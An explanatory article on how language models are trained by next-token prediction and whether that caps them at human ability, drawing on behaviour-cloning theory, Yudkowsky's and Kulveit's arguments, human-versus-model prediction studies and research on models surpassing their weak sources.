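# What language models learn from predicting human text, beyond imitating its authors

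## How are language models trained, and what is behaviour cloning?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents that write software or operate a web browser. Developers first train the network to predict how existing documents continue, using an enormous number of books, web pages, scientific papers, forum threads and pieces of program code, most of them written by people. Robotics researchers had long used a similar method, called behaviour cloning, in which they record a skilled person and train a program to predict what the person does. The comparison with behaviour cloning has shaped what people expect of language models, including the belief that a model which learned from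 humans cannot do better than humans.

### Tokens and the loss

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries. At each position in a document, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next.

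Cross-entropy loss measures the model's error. For a single token it is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The loss is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 2 bits when p is 0.25, about 10 bits when p is one in a thousand, and zero when p is 1. Adding the losses of successive tokens corresponds to multiplying their probabilities. If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, their total loss is 4 bits, and the model's probability for the whole sequence is 2⁻⁴, or 1/16. Lowering the total loss is therefore the same as making whole documents in the collection more probable.

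This measure penalizes overconfidence heavily. Suppose a phrase continues with "yes" three times in four and with "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. The average loss is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 1.67 bits at 0.99, because the occasional "no" then adds a large loss. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, though some loss remains. Training therefore pushes the model toward the actual distribution of continuations in the data, whether or not the most common one is correct.

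*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) describes the training procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. The procedure goes through each document position by position, and makes the token that actually came next more likely given the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens always come from the document. When the model predicts token 51, its input includes the real token 50, even if the model would have predicted a different one.

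### From predictor to generator

To generate text with the trained model, a program gives it some opening text, called the prompt, and the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Computing these probabilities from the prompt is called conditioning on the prompt. The program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and gives the longer text back to the model to get the next token. A long text produced by repeating these steps is called a rollout. From the second generated token on, the model is conditioning partly on its own output, which it never did during training.

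The program can draw tokens in different ways without changing what the model learned. The usual setting is the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those values at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 the most likely falls to 0.47 while the least likely rises to 0.19. In the limit as T approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* continue the words "The city of Paris is" in several ways. Greedy decoding gives "the capital of France", and drawing from the full learned distribution gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". Drawing only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90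 per cent of the probability gives a sensible remark about architecture. The nonsense example is exaggerated, but thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a small probability, and in a long rollout one of them will eventually be drawn.

Language models are first trained to predict existing documents. This phase, called pre-training, is the largest, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur in its data. Developers turn it into an assistant or an agent through post-training, which covers all later training. Part of post-training is still prediction, on a smaller and more selective set of example replies. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the ones that score well more likely. According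 to McGoldrick, pre-training makes a token more likely because it appeared in the data, while reinforcement learning does so because the attempt that contained it earned a high reward.

### Cloning a driver and a pilot

Behaviour cloning means learning a skill by predicting what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. One of the first examples was ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle. Pomerleau trained it on simulated pictures of roads (*ALVINN*, 1988). *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later method, in which a person drove a modified Chevrolet van while the network learned to output the driver's current steering direction from the current camera image. After five minutes of this training, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road not covered in training.

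*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the use of behavioural cloning in a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, from take-off to landing, and the simulator logged about 90,000 events. A learning program condensed the logs into rules of the form "if the nose is low and the aircraft is moving, pull back on the stick", and the rules served as an autopilot. The researchers built a separate clone for each pilot because the pilots flew the plan differently.

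In general, behaviour cloning means choosing the settings that make the recorded actions most probable, given the task and everything that came before each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives this as a single formula, which does not include success at the task. Bain and Sammut saw the consequence in their autopilots, which had no representation of a goal and could fail entirely in situations outside the range of the recordings.

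### Why small errors compound

A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so a recording of their driving has no examples of steering back from the edge. If a network trained on that recording drifts, it ends up in positions the driver was never in, where its steering is less reliable, and it may drift further. To supply the missing examples, Pomerleau used software to make 14 more images from each camera image, shifted and rotated as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. The software also calculated the steering that would correct each error.

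Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a theorem about this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose that a task lasts T steps (T here is not temperature), that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and that the clone chooses wrongly with probability ε in the states its demonstrator visits. If mistakes did not affect later steps, they would add about Tε to the total penalty. Because mistakes can affect later steps, Ross and Bagnell's bound is larger: the clone's mistakes add at most T²ε.

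*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple, informal explanation of the square. If the clone's error rate is ε, its first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). A clone that never recovers gets that step and all later ones wrong, a total of T − t + 1 steps. Summed over t, the expected loss is roughly T²ε/2 when errors are rare. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the clone loses an average of 0.055 steps on a ten-step task and 4.9 on a hundred-step task, about 89 times as many.

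Some problems do behave this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example much like text generation, in which a predictor that rarely errs when given the correct previous output can be wrong on nearly half of a long sequence when given its own outputs instead. Yet the squared growth depends on mistakes that cannot be recovered from quickly. Ross and colleagues use this fact in a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The clone acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for each state the clone reached, and the clone trains again on the enlarged data. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear.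 *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without some assumption of this kind, no algorithm can improve on squared growth, even if it can query the demonstrator as it goes.

### What newer theory says about the bound

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that compounding error is a fundamental limitation of models that write one token at a time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to think this depends on the conditions. The older analysis counted wrong choices one step at a time. Cross-entropy loss, summed over a document's tokens, is the negative log-probability of the whole document, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole documents. A 2024 proof, restated in the paper, uses this fact to bound the error. Let n be the number of training documents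 and |Π| the number of candidate models among which training selects. If the true source of the text is one of the candidates, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and true distributions over whole texts is at most of the order of log|Π|/n. This bound does not depend directly on length, but the number of candidates must not grow too quickly with length. Language models limit that growth by sharing one set of parameters across all positions. For any score between 0 and 1 given to a finished text, such as whether a proof is correct, the model's average falls short of the source's by no more than the Hellinger distance.

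Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, score each step separately, so the total can be as large as the length H. According to their summary, the shortfall against a deterministic demonstrator scaled as H²/n in the earlier results and scales as H log|Π|/n in the new one.

The weak point is the condition that the true source be among the candidates, since a network of limited capacity is unlikely to represent exactly the distribution of all the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when the source is not among the candidates, next-token prediction can select a model whose squared error grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though another candidate has a small error that does not grow. In the worst case, every training objective that sums losses token by token has this weakness.

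Demonstrators who make mistakes create a different problem. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who slips at random with some probability at each step, and study how many recordings a clone needs to match the same expert without the slips. When slips occur about once per task or more, that number grows exponentially with the length of the task, roughly because recordings without slips become so rare. At a 2 per cent slip rate, only about one 500-step recording in 24,000 has no slips. If the clone can act for itself and query the same unreliable expert along the way, the number of recordings it needs grows only polynomially with length.

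Imitation errors can grow faster in robots than in language models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for continuous actions, such as forces and steering angles, the errors of simple, smooth clones can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. With discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. Practitioners in both fields still take the problem seriously. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) invokes the squared bound for web-browsing agents, which learn from a teacher's recorded sessions and then have to act on pages reached by their own clicks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee successful execution, but it attributes failures to gaps in the data and to training choices rather than to supervised learning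 as such.

### How far pre-training is behaviour cloning

Next-token prediction has the same objective as behaviour cloning, term for term, if the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action adds its token to the text. Rohatgi and colleagues treat it this way. On this reading, the training documents are demonstrations and the people who wrote them are the experts.

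The phrase "the experts" is a problem for language models, because they learn from millions of authors at once, whereas Bain and Sammut could train a separate clone for each pilot. Zhu notes that a clone trained on pooled demonstrations approximates the mixture. A language model therefore doesn't copy any single person's competence. After "The capital of Australia is", some authors wrote Canberra and some wrote Sydney, and a well-trained base model gives each a share of the probability. The shares depend on the earlier text, so Canberra gets a larger share in an encyclopedia entry than in a thread of pub-quiz blunders.

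Much of the text also records outcomes that nobody chose. A chemist chooses to heat a sample but not the temperature at which it melts. A server log contains the errors that came back as well as the commands an engineer typed, and a game record contains the result as well as the moves. Zhu observes that the same training objective covers both, so the model learns how people act by predicting their actions and learns something about how the world responds by predicting outcomes. "Imitation" is an odd word for predicting outcomes, which can be harder than recording them, since the chemist only had to read a thermometer.

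Prompts can also differ from the training data. The simulator autopilots flew the same flight plan as the pilots, but most prompts of more than a few words appear in no document, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different strings of 20 tokens. The theoretical guarantees apply to contexts from the same distribution as the training data. When a prompt is unlike anything in that data, there is no record of what an author wrote next, and the continuation depends on how the network generalises.

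### The human-ceiling inference

A popular argument holds that a language model is capped at human level because it learned from humans. This argument rests on two premises. The first is that pre-training rewards agreement with what people wrote. The second is that a model that agreed perfectly with a demonstrator would perform as well as the demonstrator, and compounding errors could only make it worse. Zhu states the second premise carefully, writing that behaviour cloning has "no explicit mechanism for improving beyond the demonstrated behavior". McGoldrick illustrates the idea with chess. A system trained on grandmasters' games predicts the move that a grandmaster would probably play, while an idealised engine that has explored every possible game plays the move most likely to win.

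The theorems give the inference only limited support. Ross and Bagnell's bound limits how much worse a clone can be than its demonstrator, but not how much better. The result about whole texts implies a kind of ceiling, since a model that matched its source exactly would, at temperature 1 and on prompts like those in its training data, score the same as the source on average. But the source is a mixture of millions of people, so "human level" could mean the average author, the best author on each subject, or something no individual has reached. The ceiling also applies only at temperature 1, and tokens can be drawn in other ways. Even the early clones did not reproduce their demonstrators faithfully. Bain and Sammut report a "clean-up effect", in which the learning program discarded the pilots' inconsistent and inattentive actions as noise, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly.

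## Does predicting human text stop rewarding ability at human level?

The human-ceiling inference rests on the assumption that a network gains nothing by becoming more able than the people whose text it predicts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, disputed this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short post about OpenAI's GPT language models. He used a series of cases to argue that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

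### Texts that are easier to write than to predict

The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Its author could pick the primes and multiply them, but a model reads the product first, so it can only predict the primes by factoring. If the primes have 100 digits, there are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ possibilities for the first one. A model that cannot factor would therefore incur a loss of about 324 bits on it, while a model that can factor would incur almost none. If the author had printed the primes first, the model would only have needed to multiply them.

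Web pages also contain hashes followed by the text they came from. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Yudkowsky compares predicting these pages with the task of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could produce a realistic page by making up a text, calculating its hash and printing the hash first. A model that has to predict the text behind a particular hash would have to break the hash function.

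Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, and reporters write about events that have already happened, but a model has to predict both from the preceding text. People may spend days revising a passage, while a model predicts each token in one pass through the network. Yudkowsky guessed that a pass took about 200 steps in GPT-4. Predicting a person's mistake can also require knowing how that person goes wrong, which the person doesn't need to know to make it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone's errors convincingly without being as error-prone herself. Some mistakes don't require this knowledge, since a model can learn a common misspelling as easily as the correct spelling.

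He calls his last case perhaps the simplest. Someone asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no skill. A hypothetical mind hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker ever posted online, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. If "mongo" is a single token, this mind's loss is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. A model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of about 15.6 bits. A model that had learned the sound of the invented words, and narrowed the field to a thousand equally likely candidates, would have a loss of about 10 bits. The loss depends only on the probability given to the actual token, so better predictions lower it however clever the speaker was.

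### The world behind the text

In an earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No.*, Nardo (2022) reached the same conclusion by considering how text is produced. The post imagines a future model, GPT-N, trained on everything people have put online. It argues that GPT-N would need to know more than people know, because the process that produced the text includes everything those people were writing about, and some of that is beyond any human's ability.

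Nardo's example is Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. Suppose the training data include many games between copies of Stockfish. A person typed or uploaded the games, but the program chose the moves, and a model that played chess at Stockfish's level would predict them better than a model that played like a person. For Nardo, GPT-N would have learned chess if either some part of the network worked as a chess engine, or a programmer could build a short, fast engine by giving GPT-N the opening of "a game between two Stockfish engines" and playing whichever move it predicted. One commenter added the example of share price records, where no human could reliably predict the next token.

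### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepted the conclusion but rejected part of the reasoning. Yudkowsky had written that it was "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. Kulveit replied on the Alignment Forum that this comparison is something like a type error. He argued that brains, among other things, predict their own sensory input, and that this task also keeps rewarding ability beyond human level. Perfectly predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in an eye would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. Physicists who learned to predict the readings of a particle detector were working on a small part of the task of predicting sensory input.

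Comparing how hard it is to predict one's senses and to predict web text requires a standard of performance for each. Suppose the standards are predicting one's senses well enough to live as a person and predicting web text as well as GPT-4. People fail the second and GPT-4 failed the first, so the comparison ranks neither above the other. A phone can store a 50,000-digit number that no person could memorise, but nobody concludes that the phone is more intelligent. Kulveit thinks people and models differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their limits, and that a task's difficulty reveals little about what a system trained on it will learn. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, 2023) develops the parallel between people and models using active inference, a theory of the brain as a system that predicts its senses and acts on the world. It concludes that the main thing language models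 lacked was a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was arguing against the inference that training on human text limits ability to human level. In later reviews on LessWrong, one reviewer complained that the post supports only the modest claim that GPTs are trained to predict, while its title makes a stronger claim about what GPTs are. Another pointed out that practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, leaves room above human performance, and that training on such a task will not necessarily stop at human competence. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant. On that reading, text is not special, and the argument against a ceiling doesn't depend on any comparison to being human.

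### What the argument supports

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that the loss keeps falling as ability rises past the human level, that real networks will reach that level of ability, and that a network that reaches it will think unlike a person.

The cases about primes, hashes and Stockfish show that the loss keeps rewarding improvement. In each case, the training data can contain text that a model would predict with lower loss if it had an ability beyond that of the person who posted the text. One such case is enough to refute the claim that human authorship alone sets a ceiling on the ability the loss rewards.

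These arguments do not show that a network will acquire the ability. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT obviously would not factor large numbers, and Nardo allowed that the architecture might be incapable of playing chess at Stockfish's level. A sceptic in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post objected that a list of extremely hard predictions is interesting only if realistic networks, with realistic amounts of data, could come close to making them. The reply was that the post rebuts a supposed limit and does not forecast near-perfect prediction. Both are right, and answering the sceptic's question requires looking at actual networks.

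Yudkowsky's claim that GPTs think unlike humans is an inference. He writes that because the training task differs from the task of being human and is harder, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. This inference depends mostly on the tasks being different, since a harder task could still have a human-like solution. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) makes a related distinction between a system's cognition and its outputs, so human-sounding text need not come from a human-like process. Scott Alexander emphasises the similarities in his essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that brains also organise themselves by predicting their next sensory input, and that the training task doesn't reveal the resulting mechanism in either case. He cites Anthropic research showing that its model Claude predicts where a line of text will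 break by tracking its position in the line with spiral-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space. That seems alien, but Alexander notes that brain cells which track a person's location may use comparably strange geometry.

### Randomness, depth and rarity

No amount of ability can remove all of the loss. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) splits the average loss into the entropy of the text, which is its real unpredictability, and a term for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Better training reduces only the mismatch. For the phrase that continues with "yes" three times in four, the lowest possible average loss is 0.81 bits, all of it entropy. No predictor can average less than one bit of loss per toss of a fair coin. If whatever led the speaker to choose "mongo" left no trace in the earlier text or the training data, no predictor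 could justify giving it a probability of 20 per cent.

It's hard to know how much of a model's remaining loss is entropy. As *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) explains, a model's loss gives only an upper limit on the entropy of the text, which for English comes to roughly 1 bit per character. A better model could always lower that limit.

A second restriction is the amount of computation per token. Nardo, quoted in the Alignment Forum discussion, distinguishes the network from the rollouts it generates. The network makes one pass through a fixed number of layers, whereas a long rollout can carry out a calculation over many tokens. During pre-training, the network can't insert its own working between the tokens of a document. If a list of factored numbers doesn't show the working, the network has to find the first digits of the prime in a single pass. A network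 might therefore be unable to reach an ability that the loss would reward. Training also proceeds by small adjustments. These can improve chess gradually, since slightly better play predicts slightly more of Stockfish's moves, but they may not lead to a method for reversing a hash, since a half-learned one probably predicts nothing.

A token's rarity also affects how much a model gains from predicting it better. Suppose that one token in a million resembles "mongo", and that a model improves on all of them from 15.6 bits to 2.3. Its average loss falls by only 0.0000133 bits per token. Reducing the loss on every token by a thousandth of a bit would lower the average 75 times as much, so a network with limited capacity has more to gain from common patterns. Rare text can still be plentiful in absolute terms. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025)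 puts the training data of Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, at up to 15 trillion words, a millionth of which is 15 million. It also cites evidence that models sometimes memorise a passage after seeing it a handful of times.

### People against models

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter and estimated 1.3 bits per character. *LLMZip* (2023) reported 0.71 bits per character for LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta, though on different text.

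*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models on the same passages. Sixty participants read random extracts from web pages and guessed each next token, learning the right answer after each guess. They got 29 per cent of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 scored 56 per cent, and GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Tokens are unfamiliar to people, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

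Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities as well as the top guess, and nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. So in a second game, players compared the true next token with one drawn from a small version of GPT-2 and stated how likely each was. Because all the probabilities add up to 1, a player's probability for the true token equals 1 divided by the sum of every token's likelihood relative to the true token. The researchers estimated that sum from a sample. People again did worse than the small GPT-2, but this result is weaker because it is based on 120 choices of passage and token, players had only eleven possible answers, and some found the scoring hard to understand. The game also partly measured how well people state probabilities.

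These models were poor writers by human standards. Shlegeris and colleagues' explanation is that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. Matching humans on the loss therefore takes much less ability than matching them at writing or reasoning. Models had already passed human level on the loss when they could barely write a coherent story. Developers kept lowering the loss with larger networks and more data, and the models improved at tasks where people had still been ahead.

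Lavreniuk and colleagues repeated Shannon's game in January 2026 with 184 volunteers and Ukrainian news sentences. The volunteers saw the first 70 characters and guessed each following character until they were right. Upper and lower bounds on the entropy can be calculated from how many guesses they needed. For example, if people need one guess 80 per cent of the time, two guesses 10 per cent and three guesses 10 per cent, the bounds are 0.92 and 0.26 bits per character. The volunteers' bounds were 1.20 and 0.60. The best models scored about 0.7, and Google's Gemma 3 base models improved from 0.98 at 1 billion parameters to 0.72 at 27 billion.

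The comparison between 1.20 and 0.7 is less decisive than it looks. The researchers had discarded the worst 65 per cent of sessions, many of which they attributed to low effort. Keeping those sessions raises the upper bound to 1.83, and discarding 80 per cent lowers it to 0.90. The models' scores also lie between the two human bounds, and the models' text included capital letters and punctuation, which the volunteers did not see. The test is consistent with models predicting better than people, but the direct comparison by Shlegeris and colleagues is stronger evidence.

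Language models predict text better when given long contexts, an advantage that no guessing game with people has measured. Shannon thought that the benefit of more context levelled off at about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the loss of four models on web pages was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, though on poems it seemed to level off. During training, a model quickly reached nearly its final performance with short contexts and improved much more slowly with long ones. So using distant context still lowers the loss, and networks gradually learn to use it.

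Oh and Linzen trace the models' lead over human readers to two kinds of memory. The first is memory for facts in the training text. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, a tiny fraction of what a model trains on. Many readers cannot complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a model that has stored the fact can predict "Tupelo". The second is memory for the text being read, since a model can look back at the exact words of a passage many pages earlier. The lead therefore doesn't by itself show that models reason better.

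There is some evidence that models process text differently from people. Until about 2022, language models that predicted text better also gave better estimates of how long people would spend reading each word. After that, the models that predicted text best gave worse estimates. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, isolated one cause. People and GPT-2 made similar predictions the first time they saw a passage, but diverged when it was repeated, because GPT-2 could make much better use of the earlier copy. The researchers traced this to a few components in a middle layer. When they made those components favour recent words, the model behaved much more like a person, which suggests that the difference arose mostly because people forget the earlier text.

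Predicting what people write also differs from predicting what they would guess comes next. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 human suggestions for the next word. When about three in four people had given the same word, the best-fitting model, from the Pythia family of small research models, typically gave it a probability of only about 0.25. Larger models ranked people's answers more accurately. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that the low probabilities reflect poor calibration. They may also reflect the training task, since authors often don't write the obvious word that people tend to agree on when asked for a likely one.

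### When models wrote the text

One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post remarked that by 2024 the question of a model trained only on human text was academic, because developers were also using synthetic data and other kinds of training. Text from language models is also now common on the web, and developers cannot filter all of it out. Some of it contains answers that a model reached through many steps of reasoning, so a later model that predicts such an answer directly is in the same position as one that predicts Stockfish's moves.

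In 2026 several posts on LessWrong extended this argument. A network can lower its loss by recognising another model's writing and predicting how that model tends to continue. If the two networks are similar, the easiest way to do this might be for the network to draw on how it would continue the text itself. Pre-training would then reward a network for modelling other language models and, indirectly, for modelling itself. The claim about self-modelling is speculative, because a network's own output does not exist until after its pre-training. It can learn only from other models' writing, and it might learn their habits as it learns those of any author, without modelling itself.

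Chopra (2026), in *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*, ran a quick test in September 2026. He gave 12 recent headlines to GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019, which continued each for 96 to 512 tokens. Qwen3 4B, a much newer base model from Alibaba, then continued GPT-2's text without access to GPT-2's own continuation. Chopra compared Qwen's continuation with GPT-2's hidden one and with the same position in an article Qwen wrote from the headline alone. Qwen's continuation shared more wording with GPT-2's than with Qwen's own article.

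A simpler explanation for that result is that both models were continuing the same GPT-2 passage, with the same names, topic and half-finished sentence, while Qwen's independent article had differed from the start. Any competent predictor might show the same overlap, even one never trained on text from a language model. A useful control would be to test such a model, or to have Qwen and GPT-2 both continue a passage written by a person.

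Chopra also added "Year: 20" to the end of each article and let Qwen complete the date. Qwen gave earlier years for GPT-2's articles than for its own, and the difference remained after he removed articles that mentioned a year. But GPT-2 learned from web pages written before 2019, so Qwen may only have been detecting older prose. In one of his examples, GPT-2's passage describes a study of children with ADHD and a control group, and in both models' continuations the children with ADHD, oddly, do better. This may be a sign that Qwen had learned patterns typical of GPT-2, but it is one example, and Chopra chose it after seeing the results.

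Other work on self-prediction gives little evidence about this effect of pre-training. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) attributes models' knowledge of themselves largely to post-training, where anticipating what users expect of an assistant is useful. *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. They concluded that models can learn about themselves by introspection, partly because a model whose behaviour they had altered predicted the new behaviour. The results are evidence of this ability, but they don't show whether model-written text in the training data contributed to it. One way to find out would be to train otherwise identical base models with and without such text and give them the same test.

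## How can a model know or do more than anyone it learned from?

Pre-training rewards abilities that none of the text's authors had, but a network has only their text to learn from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on the games of weak players and found that some played better than every player in the data. They called this transcendence and formally defined it.

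Suppose that the training text comes from k sources, f₁ to f_k. Each source gives some probability to every possible answer to a question, and a reward measures how good each answer is. R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a set of test questions. A model h, trained on all the sources together, transcends them if

R(h) > max R(fᵢ),

that is, if it earns more on average than the best single source. Beating the average source is not enough. The result also depends on the test, since a model that has learned from a lawyer and a doctor might beat both on a general quiz without matching the lawyer on law.

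Zhang and colleagues first show when a model cannot outperform its best source. If every source is equally likely to have answered any given question, a model that fits the data perfectly gives each answer the average of the sources' probabilities. At temperature 1, its reward is then the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The human-ceiling inference holds under these conditions, but it no longer holds if the model samples tokens at a lower temperature or if the sources write about different things.

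*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its best source. The model can average out the sources' independent errors, draw on whichever source has the relevant knowledge, or combine knowledge that no single source has in full.

### Averaging out independent errors

If many players in a chess position each choose the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of six other moves 10 per cent of the time, a model that has learned these frequencies exactly also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the program squares each probability and rescales, so the best move gets 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73 per cent. At temperature 0 the model plays the best move every time, which is far more reliable than any of the players it learned from.

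Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, so it can favour a mistake that many of them share. Suppose that 45 per cent of players fall for the same mistake, 40 per cent find the best move, and the rest divide evenly among five other moves. At temperature 0.5, the mistake's share rises to 55 per cent and the best move's share rises to 44 per cent. At temperature 0, the model always makes the mistake.

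The chess study tested this with small language models of 50 million parameters, trained on text records of games from the website Lichess. Zhang and colleagues gave them no rules, no view of the board and no player ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1450 to 1500, but at temperature 1 they did not exceed their caps.

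The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and the vote removes these blunders if the players make different ones.

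The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the same may not hold between 1500 and 2000. The researchers measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found the most variety in the data capped at 1000 and the least in the data capped at 1500. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only three data sets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. They also caution that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions a human expert could not.

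Researchers can't control what each player in a set of chess records knows, so Abreu and colleagues simulated their experts. They took a network of facts with the structure of Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the people and places in it with fictional ones that no model could have read about. Each simulated expert received a copy of the network with some facts wrong and produced paragraphs of simple sentences about it. The researchers trained GPT-2 on these paragraphs and asked it to complete sentences about the facts. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model got more than 80 per cent right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

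The jump from 20 to 80 per cent is less surprising if you count the votes. If a question has 50 plausible wrong answers, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right one, while each wrong answer gets only one or two votes. However, the simulated experts made their mistakes independently, unlike people who read the same newspapers.

Voting also helps little when one member of the group is better than the others. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that in three of four studies, a group of AI models that deliberated together did not outperform its best member. In the forecasting study, Google's Gemini alone was more accurate than the group.

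### Drawing on whoever knows the matter

Where misconceptions are common, a model can still surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts, a and b, let g(a|x) be the probability that a, rather than b, wrote the text about question x, and let r_x(a) be the reward that a earns on that question on average. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can transcend both experts at temperature 1 only if

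E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. In words, the expert who writes more about a question must tend to be the one who answers it better.

On question x, the model's reward is g(a|x) r_x(a) + g(b|x) r_x(b). This exceeds a's reward by g(b|x)(r_x(b) − r_x(a)) and b's reward by g(a|x)(r_x(a) − r_x(b)). The model beats both experts only if both differences are positive on average, and adding them gives the condition.

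Suppose a lawyer correctly answers 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduces the mixture scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78 per cent. The model only matches its training text, which is more accurate across the two subjects than either author because each wrote mostly about their own field. If both had written equally about everything, the model would also score 60 per cent.

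The condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, one expert might answer 90 per cent of all questions correctly and write 80 per cent of the text, while the other answers 50 per cent correctly and writes the rest. The expression is then positive, but the model scores only 82 per cent, which is below the better expert's 90.

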